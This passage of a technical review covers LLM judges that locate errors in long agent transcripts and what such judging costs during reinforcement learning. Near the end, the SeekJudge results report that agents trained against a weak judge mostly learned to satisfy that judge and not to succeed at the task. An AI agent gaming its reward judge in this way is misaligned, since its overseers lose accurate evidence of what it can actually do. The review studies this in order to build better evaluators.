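The closest comparison for dialogues is *SKG-Eval*, which keeps a running record of facts and matched human ratings better than GPT-4o did with the full history. It also checks for contradictions, so its lead doesn't come only from condensing the text.

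### Three levels of detail in TrajDebug

Qi and colleagues' TrajDebug varies the level of detail within a run. Before it looks for errors, a model writes three versions of every step: a detailed one of up to 3,000 characters, a medium one of up to 1,200 and a brief one of up to 600. To check a step, TrajDebug uses the detailed version of that step and the task instructions, the medium version of the previous two steps, and brief notes on everything earlier. The paper's appendix describes an arrangement that keeps more detail, with detailed versions of the previous two steps and medium ones of those three to five steps back.

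The compression instructions address several of the losses described above. All three versions must keep constraints, plans and conditions of the form "if X then Y". The model must copy names, numbers with their units, identifiers, dates and error messages exactly, and if space runs out it must drop the surrounding prose first. In the lamp run, this should preserve 881 and 882. The instructions may not be enough for the kettle run, because a two-page returns policy could contain dozens of rules and 600 characters is only about 100 words.

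To test how much the three versions help, Qi and colleagues replaced them with the plain truncation used for their single-prompt judges and left the rest of TrajDebug unchanged. The table shows exact-step accuracy, with Qwen3-235B as the model throughout.

| Method | Customer service | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajDebug with three levels of detail | 52.75% | 24.41% | 38.58% |
| TrajDebug with truncated text | 20.00% | 15.12% | 17.56% |
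| A single prompt with truncated text | 42.75% | 17.44% | 30.10% |

The drop from 38.58% to 17.56% was by far the largest from removing any one component. Qi and colleagues conclude that preserving evidence at different levels of detail is essential. But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the customer-service runs the single prompt found the critical step in 171 of 400 cases from text truncated in the same way, while TrajDebug found it in only 80. So in at least 91 runs, TrajDebug missed a step that the single prompt found from similarly truncated text.

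TrajDebug may be more sensitive to gaps because it needs quotations from both sides of a conflict, so a cut through either passage can remove the right answer. A later stage checks whether the agent repaired each error, and if the repair is missing from the text, a harmless error can look like the cause of the failure. A judge given a single prompt can still guess well from incomplete evidence. Qi and colleagues may also have tuned the later stages to work with compressed steps. They don't report which of these effects caused the drop.

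The experiment shows that this pipeline needs its summaries, but not that summaries are better than the original text, because no version of TrajDebug read the steps in full. Even with the summaries, in 42.1% of its failures TrajDebug had never flagged the step with the critical error as an error. The paper does not separate cases where the summaries left out the evidence from those where the model had the evidence and overlooked it.

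The method also uses a lot of tokens. Brief notes on 100 earlier steps can take 60,000 characters, or about 20,000 tokens, and TrajDebug sends such notes again for every step it checks. Across all seven sets of runs, it used 1.38 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as a single prompt. Running the single prompt 40 times and taking the most common answer used about as many tokens and reached 29.6% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for TrajDebug, so the extra tokens alone don't explain its lead. But the design is a poor fit for a developer who wants to summarise to save money.

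### Checking summaries against the transcript

A developer can have a model compare each statement in a summary with the original transcript. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tested this on 300 entries from agents' summaries of their own work, half of them decisions and half unfinished tasks. Two models were better at recognising whether an entry had a source in the history than whether it was correct. When one of them, Jev, accepted an entry as supported, it was right 96.9% of the time, but it accepted only 64.2% of the supported entries. Deleting everything it rejected would remove most invented entries, but also more than a third of the supported ones. Such a check also can't restore facts that the summariser left out.

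The alternative is to let the judge look up evidence. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge with a fixed input cannot obtain missing evidence before it decides, and newer systems search for it instead. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for runs by computer-use agents, using four agents of its own that share one model. One condenses each step into a few lines, and another acts as judge and reads the resulting timeline. When the judge needs more evidence, it selects a screenshot and has another agent answer a specific question about it. In the paper's tests, verdicts got worse as more screenshots from the same run shared one input, even when the decisive one was always included. This supports looking closely at a few selected screenshots.

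The summary then works as an index. It no longer has to contain every fact, but it does have to show the judge where to look. *Wait...what was I doing?* points out that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to search for it, and the same applies to a judge. For step 3 of the kettle run, "Opened the returns policy" gives the judge no particular reason to go back to the full text. "Two-page returns policy with separate rules for clearance and damaged items; full text available" gives the judge a reason without stating any of the rules.

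## Is it better to judge a transcript in pieces?

A developer can divide a transcript among several calls instead of cutting or summarising it. Every line then reaches a judge in its original wording, and each call has to assess only a small part of the run. But the developer has to combine the partial verdicts, and a judge can spot some errors only by seeing two distant parts of the transcript together.

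### Five ways to divide the work

The table shows how each scheme would handle a run of 120 steps.

| Scheme | Procedure | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping windows | Judge steps 1–20, then 11–30, then 21–40, and so on | 11 |
| Step by step | Give the judge step 1, then steps 1–2, then steps 1–3, and ask each time whether the newest step is the error; stop at the first yes | Up to 120 |
| Binary search | Ask which half of the run contains the error, then split that half, until one step is left | 7 |
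| Hierarchy | Judge six parts of 20 steps, then have a final judge read the six reports | 7 |
| Search | Have the judge form a suspicion, look up passages that could confirm or refute it, and repeat | Varies |

Windows catch only errors whose evidence is nearby. If each window has *w* steps and shares *o* of them with the next, two steps that are *d* apart always appear together in some window when *d* ≤ *o*, and never when *d* ≥ *w*. In between, the chance is

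(*w* − *d*) ÷ (*w* − *o*).

With windows of 20 steps that overlap by 10, two steps 15 apart fall in the same window half the time. In the kettle run, the refund at step 60 breaks a rule stated at step 3, so no window shorter than 58 steps can contain both.

Step-by-step judging avoids this problem because the call for step 60 includes the policy. But the last calls are nearly as long as the whole transcript, so the method narrows the question more than it shortens the input. It also stops at the first yes, so a false alarm at step 10 ends the search before the judge reaches the refund.

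Binary search needs few calls, but every one has to be right. If the judge picks the correct half 90% of the time, it gets all seven choices right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program, which works because every version before the bad change runs and every version after it fails. But a failed agent run contains more than seven errors on average, so both halves usually have some, and the judge has to guess which half has the critical one. Once it picks the second half of the kettle run, the later calls no longer include the policy.

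A hierarchy can lose details, as any summary can. For example, the report on steps 1–20 may leave out the line about clearance items. A judge that searches the transcript can go back for that line if something else points to a problem. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ErrorProbe, which looks for anomalies, traces them backwards from the visible symptoms, and has several agents propose, investigate and verify explanations.

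### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues used the runs in Who&When to compare three ways of judging a log: reading it all at once, judging it step by step, and binary search. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) lists the results next to those of random guessing. The judges in the table below did not have the correct answer to the task.

| Scheme | Short runs: agent | Short runs: exact step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: exact step |
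|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 53.0% | 14.5% | 52.9% | 2.1% |
| Step by step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was clearly best for naming the agent at fault. The other two schemes were slightly better at naming the step, but none of the three beat a random guess on the short runs, and the 6.9% score on the long runs represents only four of 58. When the judges also had the correct answer, step-by-step judging named the right step in 27.4% of the short runs, compared with 15.2% for whole-log judging. These results date from the time of GPT-4o, so the exact figures are out of date.

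Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models from 2026 and found the same trade-off. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole-log judging identified the right agent in 62.5% of the 184 runs but the exact step in only 14.7%. Step-by-step judging identified the agent in 45.7% and the step in 22.3%, while binary search identified the agent in 60.9% and the step in 34.8%.

The whole-log judge's score for finding the exact step is suspiciously low. Random guessing would find it in about 14% of these runs, and a judge that so often identifies the agent at fault should do much better. The judge was within one step of the right answer in 46.2% of the runs, so it may often have found the right place but given the wrong step number. A step-by-step judge can't make that mistake, because the program running it keeps track of the step number.

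Results from Qi and colleagues support this explanation. They gave the same model the same 184 runs, using a single prompt of their own, and it found the exact step in 64 of them (34.8%), as many as binary search found in Deng and colleagues' test. The wording of the prompt, or the way it numbers the steps, can therefore matter as much as the choice of scheme. Developers should number the steps clearly and test a careful single prompt before building anything more complicated.

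Judging in pieces also loses its advantage on easier material. Deng and colleagues ran the three schemes on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, whose creators planted the errors. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, whole-log judging found the exact step in 69.7% of runs, step-by-step judging in 69.0% and binary search in 64.3%. With the other two models, the best and worst schemes were less than three percentage points apart.

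### Judging a step without what follows

A step-by-step judge grades each step without access to what happens afterward. This is unavoidable if the judge has to stop an agent before it makes a mistake, but the missing context can make reasonable steps look wrong.

*Counsel* measures how often the flags from such judges are justified. The runs covered customer service and data science, and the judges did not see their own earlier verdicts. Three experienced data scientists, who could see the whole run, checked the flags.

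| Judge | Flags | Right place, sound reason | Right place, poor reason | Wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

A quarter of the flags were wrong, and another quarter pointed to a real error but explained it badly. Qwen3 had the smallest share of wrong flags, but it raised the fewest flags overall. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort correctly located 362 errors and Qwen3 only 216, so Qwen3 must have missed at least 146. The annotators did not look for errors that every judge had missed, so the data can't show any judge's recall.

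Some of the wrong flags came too early. In one data-science run, the judge objected to an intermediate step that the annotator considered reasonable. To prevent this, the judges are instructed to assume that an agent will do what it has just announced. But the annotators had information that the judges lacked, so a flag that was wrong in hindsight could have been a sensible warning at the time.

### From step verdicts to a verdict on the run

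To pass or fail a whole run, the developer has to combine the verdicts on its steps. The simplest rule fails the run if the judge flags any step. If the judge wrongly flags each correct step with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a clean run of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate per step | 6 steps | 30 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 79% | 99.8% |
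| 1% | 6% | 26% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% |

If false alarms were independent, the judge could make only one in about 2,300 correct steps and still fail no more than 5% of clean 120-step runs. But they are probably not independent. A judge that misunderstands a rule may flag every step where the rule applies in one run and none in the next, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, anywhere from 1% to 70% of clean runs could fail, depending on how concentrated the false alarms are.

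Other rules trade false alarms against missed errors. Suppose that in a set of 120-step runs, half have no errors and half have one error each. The judge catches the error 80% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. In the last row of the next table, a final judge with access to the whole run reviews each flag. It keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

| Rule for failing a run | Clean runs failed | Faulty runs failed | Difference |
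|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 70% | 94% | 24 points |
| At least two flags | 34% | 62% | 29 points |
| At least three flags | 12% | 29% | 17 points |
| Any flag that the final judge keeps | 11% | 75% | 64 points |

If each verdict is a yes or no, taking the lowest step score is the same as the first rule, and taking the mean is the same as counting flags. Neither works well here, because a clean run gets an average of 1.2 false alarms and a single real error adds less than one flag on average. The first row also overstates how well the judge detects errors, since many of the faulty runs fail only because of a false alarm on some other step.

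The final judge does much better because it removes most false alarms but few real ones. But the 90% and 10% are assumptions. If the final judge makes the same mistakes as the step judge, such as misreading the same policy, it will keep far more of the false alarms.

A developer who only needs to name the worst step of a failed run can pick the step with the highest score, without setting a pass mark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Instead of asking the model for a verdict, they trained a simple classifier to score each step from the model's internal activations at the end of that step, which reflect only the text up to that point. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier picked the right step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting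 the same model.

The researchers conclude that the models' activations contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. However, the classifier was trained on labelled runs, so it may also have learned where in a run errors usually occur or which agents usually make them. It also requires access to the activations, which commercial APIs do not normally provide.

### Errors that no piece contains

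A judge that reads a transcript in pieces can miss errors that no single piece shows. If an agent never checks a customer's eligibility, a judge reading one piece can't tell whether the check happened in another. It must either assume the check happened and miss the error, or assume it didn't and also flag runs in which the agent did check. Similarly, three $40 refunds together break a $100 limit, but the judge can't see this if the refunds are split between pieces.

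Deng and colleagues describe a case from Who&When. At step 12, an agent retrieved a ranking of films. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking but skipped *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and counted the film below it instead. At step 19, the team answered that the rankings had five films in common, when the correct number was six. The error is in step 16, but only the ranking from step 12 reveals it. If the transcript is split between these steps, a judge that reads only the second piece sees a plausible list of films.

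Repaired errors cause the opposite problem, because a judge that sees only the step with the mistake can't know that the agent later fixed it. Even the labels in Who&When can be disputed on this point. In one run, Barke and colleagues found that the team recovered from the marked error by handing the work from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. By their account, the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. A step judge that stopped at the first error would agree with the original label, but one that followed the run to the end might not. Since agents repair most of their non-critical errors, this problem is likely to be common in long runs.

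Three methods try to give each piece some knowledge of the rest.

Banerjee and colleagues' method, ECHO, keeps the full text of the step under review and its two neighbours, then progressively less of the steps further away. A program shortens the distant steps by searching for phrases such as "therefore" or "failed". This takes little compute, but it can miss a mistake that no such phrase marks, like the wrong item number in the lamp run.

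In the first versions of ECHO, a model analysed each step separately and a final judge chose among the analyses. On the short runs, with the correct answer available, this found the exact step 15.7% of the time with only the neighbouring steps as context and 19.2% with the shortened history added. Accuracy rose to 46.1% when a panel of three analysts, each assessing all the steps together, replaced the separate analyses. The panel also voted, so reading everything at once may not explain the whole gain, but analysing the run step by step clearly wasn't necessary.

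Using separate calls to identify the agent and the step lowered accuracy on the short runs from 46.1% to 28.8%, but raised it on the long runs from 23.2% to 28.1%, a gain of about three runs. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that dividing the task helps only when the input is long enough to strain the model. Doubling the panel to six analysts did not help, with accuracy of 25.9% on the long runs.

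In AgentRx, from Barke and colleagues, a model writes constraints that the agent's steps must satisfy. It writes some in advance from the tool descriptions and the company's policy, and others as the run unfolds. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. In one customer-service run, the agent told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and one constraint required counting the options in the tool's response to check that number. A final judge gets the whole run and a log of every violation.

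On 39 failed customer-service runs, a GPT-5 judge found the exact step 29.9% of the time without the log and 42.7% with it, a difference of about five runs. On 45 runs from other collections, the log raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 61.5%. This gain appeared only when the model wrote new constraints at each step. When the model wrote them all at once from the full run, the judge scored 47.4% with the log, worse than without it.

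The final judge can mistake a symptom for the cause when the log emphasises the symptom. In one run, an agent planned as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. The log emphasised a request that a safety filter had blocked at step 51, and the judge identified that as the cause instead. A long list of real violations can therefore be less useful than a short one that includes the cause.

### How DeFA connects the pieces

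DeFA, the method Deng and colleagues propose, puts the most effort into links between steps:

1. It connects related steps, such as a tool request and its result, and divides the run into segments that keep connected steps together where possible.
2. A model reads each segment in full, along with summaries of all the others, and records which later steps used information from earlier ones.
3. With the same view, the model lists steps that may violate the task's requirements. It traces where each problem came from and whether later steps relied on it, made it worse or corrected it.
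4. A final judge reads the summaries, the links and the full text of the suspected steps, and names the critical one.

In the film example, the links run from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, so the final judge can compare the retrieved table with the agent's reading of it.

The table compares DeFA with other methods on Who&When, all with GLM-5.2.

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
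| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 51.6% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% |

DeFA averaged 8.73 calls per run and ErrorProbe 6.93, so DeFA's nine-point lead did not require many more calls. DeFA also led in identifying the exact step with both of the other models. Its lead over whole-log judging shrinks from 35 points to about 10 when near misses count. If whole-log judging did poorly mainly because of errors in step numbers, the 35-point gap exaggerates the benefit of DeFA.

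When Deng and colleagues then removed segmentation from the method, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6%, so reading in pieces did help. Accuracy fell more, to 40.2%, when they kept the segments and the suspected steps but removed the links that show how each error spread. How the final judge compares the suspected steps therefore mattered more than how the method divided the text.

The right step was among the suspects in 83.2% of runs, but the final judge chose it in only 52.7%. So DeFA failed more often by choosing the wrong suspect (30.5% of runs) than by leaving the right step off the list (16.8%). Using smaller pieces or reading them more closely could reduce only the number of runs in which the right step is left off the list.

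DeFA still does poorly on long transcripts. In 29 runs of 33 to 130 steps, it found the exact step only 5 times (17.2%), although it beat the other methods. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 8% to 35%.

### When more calls make the judge worse

Qi and colleagues compared a single prompt with their own method, TrajDebug, and three other methods that use several calls. All of them were built on Qwen3-235B. AgentDebugger uses a list of error types for each phase of the agent's work. CHIEF turns the run into a graph of causes and works backwards through it.

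| Method | Customer service | Coding | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 42.8% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| AgentDebugger | 26.0% | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| AgentRx | 36.3% | 5.8% | 23.1% |
| CHIEF | 26.8% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| TrajDebug | 52.8% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

Three of the four methods did worse on average than a single call to the same model. AgentDebugger and AgentRx were only two or three points behind on average, but all three methods did much worse on the customer-service runs. On the coding runs, the longest in the comparison, the single call found the critical step in 15 of 86 runs, AgentRx in 5, and CHIEF in 2.

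One likely reason is that more calls find more errors, which gives the final judge more wrong answers to choose from. When Qi and colleagues removed the TrajDebug stage that sets aside repaired and harmless errors, accuracy on the coding runs fell to 16.3%, one fewer correct run than with the single prompt. Mistakes can also accumulate between stages. If an early call misses the critical error, the final judge may never consider it.

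The methods also seem to work best on the runs and models they were designed for. In Barke and colleagues' tests, AgentRx improved GPT-5's accuracy on customer-service runs, but it scored below a single prompt on similar runs with Qwen3. AgentDebugger beat the single prompt on household tasks, 21% to 9%, but those runs come from a benchmark by its own creators. TrajDebug and DeFA also have their best results in their own creators' papers, and neither paper tests the other method. LiteTrajEval, which uses a single call on shortened text, beat AgentRx, though on a measure that favours methods that name several steps.

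With smaller models, too, Zheng and colleagues found that the best method varied with the model and the length of the runs. They compared judging the whole log at once, judging it step by step, and naming the agent first and then the step. Many of the scores on short runs were below the 19% that Banerjee and colleagues give for random guessing.

Overall, the results favour judging a transcript in pieces to find suspect steps, then having one judge compare those steps, given the original text of each and what happened afterwards. They give little support to combining step verdicts by a fixed rule. They also provide little evidence about deciding whether a run passed or failed, because almost all of these comparisons use only failed runs and so can't measure false alarms.

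## What does judging long transcripts cost during reinforcement learning?

A judge that makes many calls per run is practical when a developer tests an agent on a hundred tasks. In reinforcement learning, the same judge may have to grade hundreds of runs before each of hundreds of updates to the agent. Those calls use many tokens, and they also slow training, because the agent can't learn from a run until the judge has graded it.

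### Where the judge sits in the training loop

*SortedRL* (2026) divides the loop into three stages: the agent's attempts (called rollouts), their evaluation, and the update. One round of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, goes as follows.

1. The agent attempts each task in a batch several times.
2. The judge gives each attempt a reward *R*, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
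3. A program compares the attempts at the same task and computes each one's advantage, *A* = (*R* − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
4. The update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely.

If the judge passes three of eight attempts, each of the three gets an advantage of 1.29. If it overlooks one of those successes, that attempt's advantage drops to −0.58, and the update discourages a correct run. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from that task.

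### Counting the tokens

The judge's input over a whole training run is

tokens = *P* × *G* × *L* × *m* × *U*,

where *P* is the number of tasks per update, *G* the attempts per task, *L* the length of a transcript, *m* the number of times the judge reads each transcript, and *U* the number of updates. With 64 tasks, 8 attempts and 60,000 tokens per transcript, a judge that reads everything once takes in about 31 million tokens per update, and about 15 billion over 500 updates.

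The method of judging sets *m*. The table assumes a run of 120 steps with 500 tokens each, and leaves out the judge's instructions.

| Scheme | Input tokens per run | Compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|
| LiteTrajEval's shortened text | about 16,000 | 0.3 |
| One pass over the full text | 60,000 | 1 |
| Windows of 20 steps, overlapping by 10 | 110,000 | 1.8 |
| Binary search | 120,000 | 2 |
| All pairs among 8 attempts | 420,000 | 7 |
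| One call per step, with all earlier text | 3,630,000 | 60 |

The last figure is so high because the call for step *k* includes the *k* − 1 steps before it again. The total for a run of *N* steps is *L*(*N* + 1) ÷ 2, so doubling the number of steps, with each step the same size, makes the total about four times as large.

Eight attempts form 28 pairs of transcripts, so a judge that compares every pair reads 56 transcripts instead of 8. For *G* attempts, comparing all pairs requires *G* − 1 times as much reading as scoring each attempt once. Showing every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position, doubles the reading, which for eight attempts makes it 14 times as much.

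### What the tokens cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported the cut from $10 and $50 on 9 November. OpenAI still charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. *SeekJudge* uses a public rate of $0.04 and $0.20 for an open model with about 9 billion parameters.

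The next table applies these prices to the 500 updates above, with one pass per transcript and 1,000 output tokens per verdict.

| Judge | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $153,600 | $12,800 | $166,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $122,880 | $10,240 | $133,120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $30,720 | $2,560 | $33,280 |
| Open 9B model | $614 | $51 | $666 |

The choice of model therefore affects cost more than most choices of scheme. Even if the 9B model made one call per step without any discount, its input would cost about $37,000, less than a third of the cost of a single pass with Fable 5.2. This comparison doesn't show whether the 9B model would be accurate enough.

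The price per token can also rise for very long transcripts. GPT-6 Astra's input price doubles for the whole request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so comparing two 140,000-token transcripts in one call costs twice as much as scoring them separately. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists no such surcharge for its recent models.

### Caching shared text

Prompt caching stores the work a model has done on the start of a prompt, so that later calls with the same opening cost less. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, for most models, 10% of the input price to reuse it. On Fable 5.2, reuse costs $0.20 per million tokens, or 2.5% of the input price.

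Step-by-step judging benefits most, because each call repeats the previous one and adds a step. With a storage rate *w* and a reuse rate *r*, its input costs

*w* + *r*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2

times as much as a single pass. For 120 steps on Fable 5.2, that is 2.7 times instead of 60, and the input for one run costs $1.31 instead of $29.04. At the usual 10% rate, it would be 7.2 times. The developer has to put the fixed instructions first and the question about the newest step last, because any change near the start makes the rest of the stored text useless.

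Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output. If each of the 120 verdicts takes 200 tokens, the output adds $0.96 per run, almost as much as the cached input.

Pairwise judging gains less from caching. The judge can reuse its processing of a transcript that comes first in several pairs, but it must process the second transcript again each time because the text before it has changed. Caching would save about a third of the input cost of judging all 28 pairs. It works better if the developer picks one attempt as a reference, puts it first in every prompt, and compares the other seven with it. The input then costs about 5% more than scoring all eight attempts once, although misjudging the reference could affect every comparison.

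Developers who run their own judge can lower the cost further. *SeekJudge* found from its server logs that each call processed only the text added since the previous call. Its cost estimates count the reused text as free.

Anthropic and OpenAI also halve the price of requests that can wait, and Anthropic's discount combines with caching. These discounts suit scoring finished test runs, but they are harder to use during training because the next update depends on the judge's verdicts.

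### Judging fewer runs, or less of each run

A program can grade some attempts without a judge. In *Mosaic* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions, the judge grades an attempt only if it ends with an answer in the required format. Developers could also skip tasks that the agent almost always passes or fails, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. If an agent passes a task 95% of the time, every attempt in a group of eight will succeed 66% of the time.

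Another option is to have a cheap judge grade every run and an expensive one check a random sample. If Fable 5.2 read 5% of the runs in the example, its input would cost about $6,100 over the 500 updates. The sample could show whether the cheap judge's errors were becoming more common as the agent changed, but it wouldn't correct each reward.

Early stopping saves many tokens in step-by-step judging because the later calls are the longest. If the judge flags an error at step 60 and stops, it has read 915,000 tokens, a quarter of the full amount. But the judge reads a run without errors to the end, so judging uses more tokens as the agent improves.

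### LiteTrajEval's measured costs

Phan and colleagues measured what their single-call method and AgentRx cost on the same 73 failed runs, using GPT-5-mini as the judge and June 2026 prices.

| | LiteTrajEval | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One: input tokens per run | 11,395 | 53,995 |
| Magentic-One: output tokens per run | 1,008 | 10,851 |
| τ-retail: input tokens per run | 7,011 | 31,882 |
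| τ-retail: output tokens per run | 2,597 | 11,773 |
| Cost of all 73 runs | $0.42 | $2.46 |
| Time for all 73 runs | 31 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Slowest run | 63 seconds | 15 minutes |

With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge, LiteTrajEval's total fell to $0.11.

Output tokens account for about 58% of LiteTrajEval's cost and 66% of AgentRx's, because GPT-5-mini's output tokens cost eight times as much as its input tokens. A developer who shortens the transcript but lets the judge write a long report may therefore save less than expected.

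Phan and colleagues did not use the method in training. At the same average cost per run, the 256,000 verdicts in the example would cost about $1,500 with LiteTrajEval and $8,600 with AgentRx. The difference in time could matter more. Even if a developer graded all the runs in parallel, each update would have to wait for the slowest verdict, which took about a minute with LiteTrajEval and about 15 minutes with AgentRx.

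### What judges read in published training runs

Published reports of agent training mostly avoid the cost of long transcripts by giving the judge something much shorter.

The judge in *Mosaic* received the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer, and had to reply with a single digit. The developers turned off its reasoning and capped its output at 10 tokens. Each of the 63 training rounds had 16 questions with 8 attempts each, so the judge gave at most 8,064 verdicts. The length of the agent's runs did not affect the cost of judging.

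*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, also has its judge compare only the final answer with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = max(0, *a* + *b* − *p*),

where *a* is the judge's score, *b* a bonus for finishing and *p* a penalty for behaviour such as repeated searches or giving up after very few tool calls. An attempt with more than one tool call in any round gets 0. The separate terms let the reward reflect some of the agent's conduct even though the judge sees only the answer.

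This approach needs a known correct answer, and it has the usual weakness of judges that see only the reply. Three other projects show the judge part of the process.

*SeekJudge*'s text timeline keeps the judge's largest single input to about 12,000 tokens for an attempt with 52 screenshots, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge, which puts many screenshots into one call. Each training run had 75 updates, with 8 attempts at each of 8 tasks per update, so the judge graded 4,800 attempts.

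*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to grade every search round of an agent that answers questions. A round counts as useful (*p* = 1) only if it finds new, relevant evidence and the reasoning is sound; otherwise, *p* = 0. An exact match with the correct answer, not the judge, determines whether the run succeeded. In successful runs, each round's share of the credit is proportional to *e*^(α*p*). With α = 1 and one useful round out of four, that round gets 1.9 times the ordinary advantage and the others get 0.7 times. In failed runs, every round gets the same share, because the researchers found it too hard to tell which round was to blame. The runs were limited to ten rounds and about 9,200 tokens, far shorter than the 60,000-token example.

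*What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to using complete runs. Its judge reads a run and writes a short diagnosis, which helps determine how much each action counts in the update. The reward itself comes from the environment. The trained agent succeeded on 78.1% of online shopping tasks with Kimi-K2.6 as the judge (256,000-token window) and 69.2% with Qwen2.5-7B (32,000-token window).

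The researchers suggest that the smaller window cut off important evidence from the long shopping runs. But Kimi-K2.6 is also a much stronger model, and its lead was just as large on household tasks (86.7% against 76.4%), where the text is short. Much of the difference may therefore be unrelated to the window. Using the environment's immediate response to each action instead of a judge gave 80.1% on shopping and 90.0% on household tasks. For these tasks, at least, the diagnoses added computation with no clear benefit over feedback the agent already had.

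### How long training waits for the judge

Only some of these reports measure how long judging takes. For comparison, the table also includes *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a study of single replies.

| Training | Time without judging | Time with judging | Judging as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, large grader | 55 s per update | 115 s | 52% |
| Single replies, smaller grader | 55 s per update | 73 s | 25% |
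| Search agents, every round graded | 8.8 hours | 11.7 hours | 25% |
| Computer-use agents, judging after each run | 40.2 s per round of interaction | 58.5 s | up to 31% |
| Computer-use agents, judging during the run | 40.9 s per round of interaction | 48.8 s | up to 16% |

The search agents also needed an extra GPU for the judge. The last two rows come from *SeekJudge* and are upper limits, because they count everything except the work of the agent and the environment. The lower share in the last row comes from preparing the timeline while the agent is still working. A judge that needs the complete transcript before starting can't save time this way.

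Judging can start on finished runs while others continue. *RollPacker* (2025) puts the judge on the same GPUs as the model being trained and grades finished replies while the longest ones are still being generated. There may be plenty of spare capacity for this, since the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage in the training that *History Rhymes* (2025) examined.

Rollouts usually take longer than grading because a model writes its tokens one after another but can read many at once. *SortedRL* reports that rollouts use 70% of computing resources for replies of up to 16,000 tokens, and *History Rhymes* found that they took more than 95% of the time when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. These figures are for reasoning models that write one long reply, and they don't show what share a judge would take if it read long agent transcripts in full.

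Smaller judges can shorten the wait for verdicts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probe, a small classifier trained on top of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. The model trained with the probe also scored higher, at 0.643 against 0.594 for the one trained with the larger judge. The probe learned from 500 single replies, which GPT-4o labelled for about $2.43. Labelling 500 long transcripts would cost more.

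### Measured effects of a weak judge

*SeekJudge* gives the most direct evidence of how a weak judge affects training. It trained agents with different judges and also applied the benchmark's rule-based check to every attempt. The table shows how much the pass rates under the judge and under the rule-based check rose over 75 updates of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Judge that gave the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rule-based pass rate | Difference |
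|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

Most of the apparent progress with CUAJudge was in satisfying the judge. The rules also make mistakes, but the other two judges showed much smaller differences, which suggests that faulty rules don't explain most of the 25-point difference. On new tasks, agents trained with CUAJudge succeeded 25.1% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the rules and 31.6% for SeekJudge. With a second model, training with CUAJudge worked slightly better than training with the rules, so a weak judge doesn't always produce a worse agent.

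Nobody broke these results down by run length, but the drop in accuracy with more screenshots suggests why length could matter. CUAJudge's precision fell from 56% to 45% while its recall rose slightly, so it passed more failed runs when given more screenshots.

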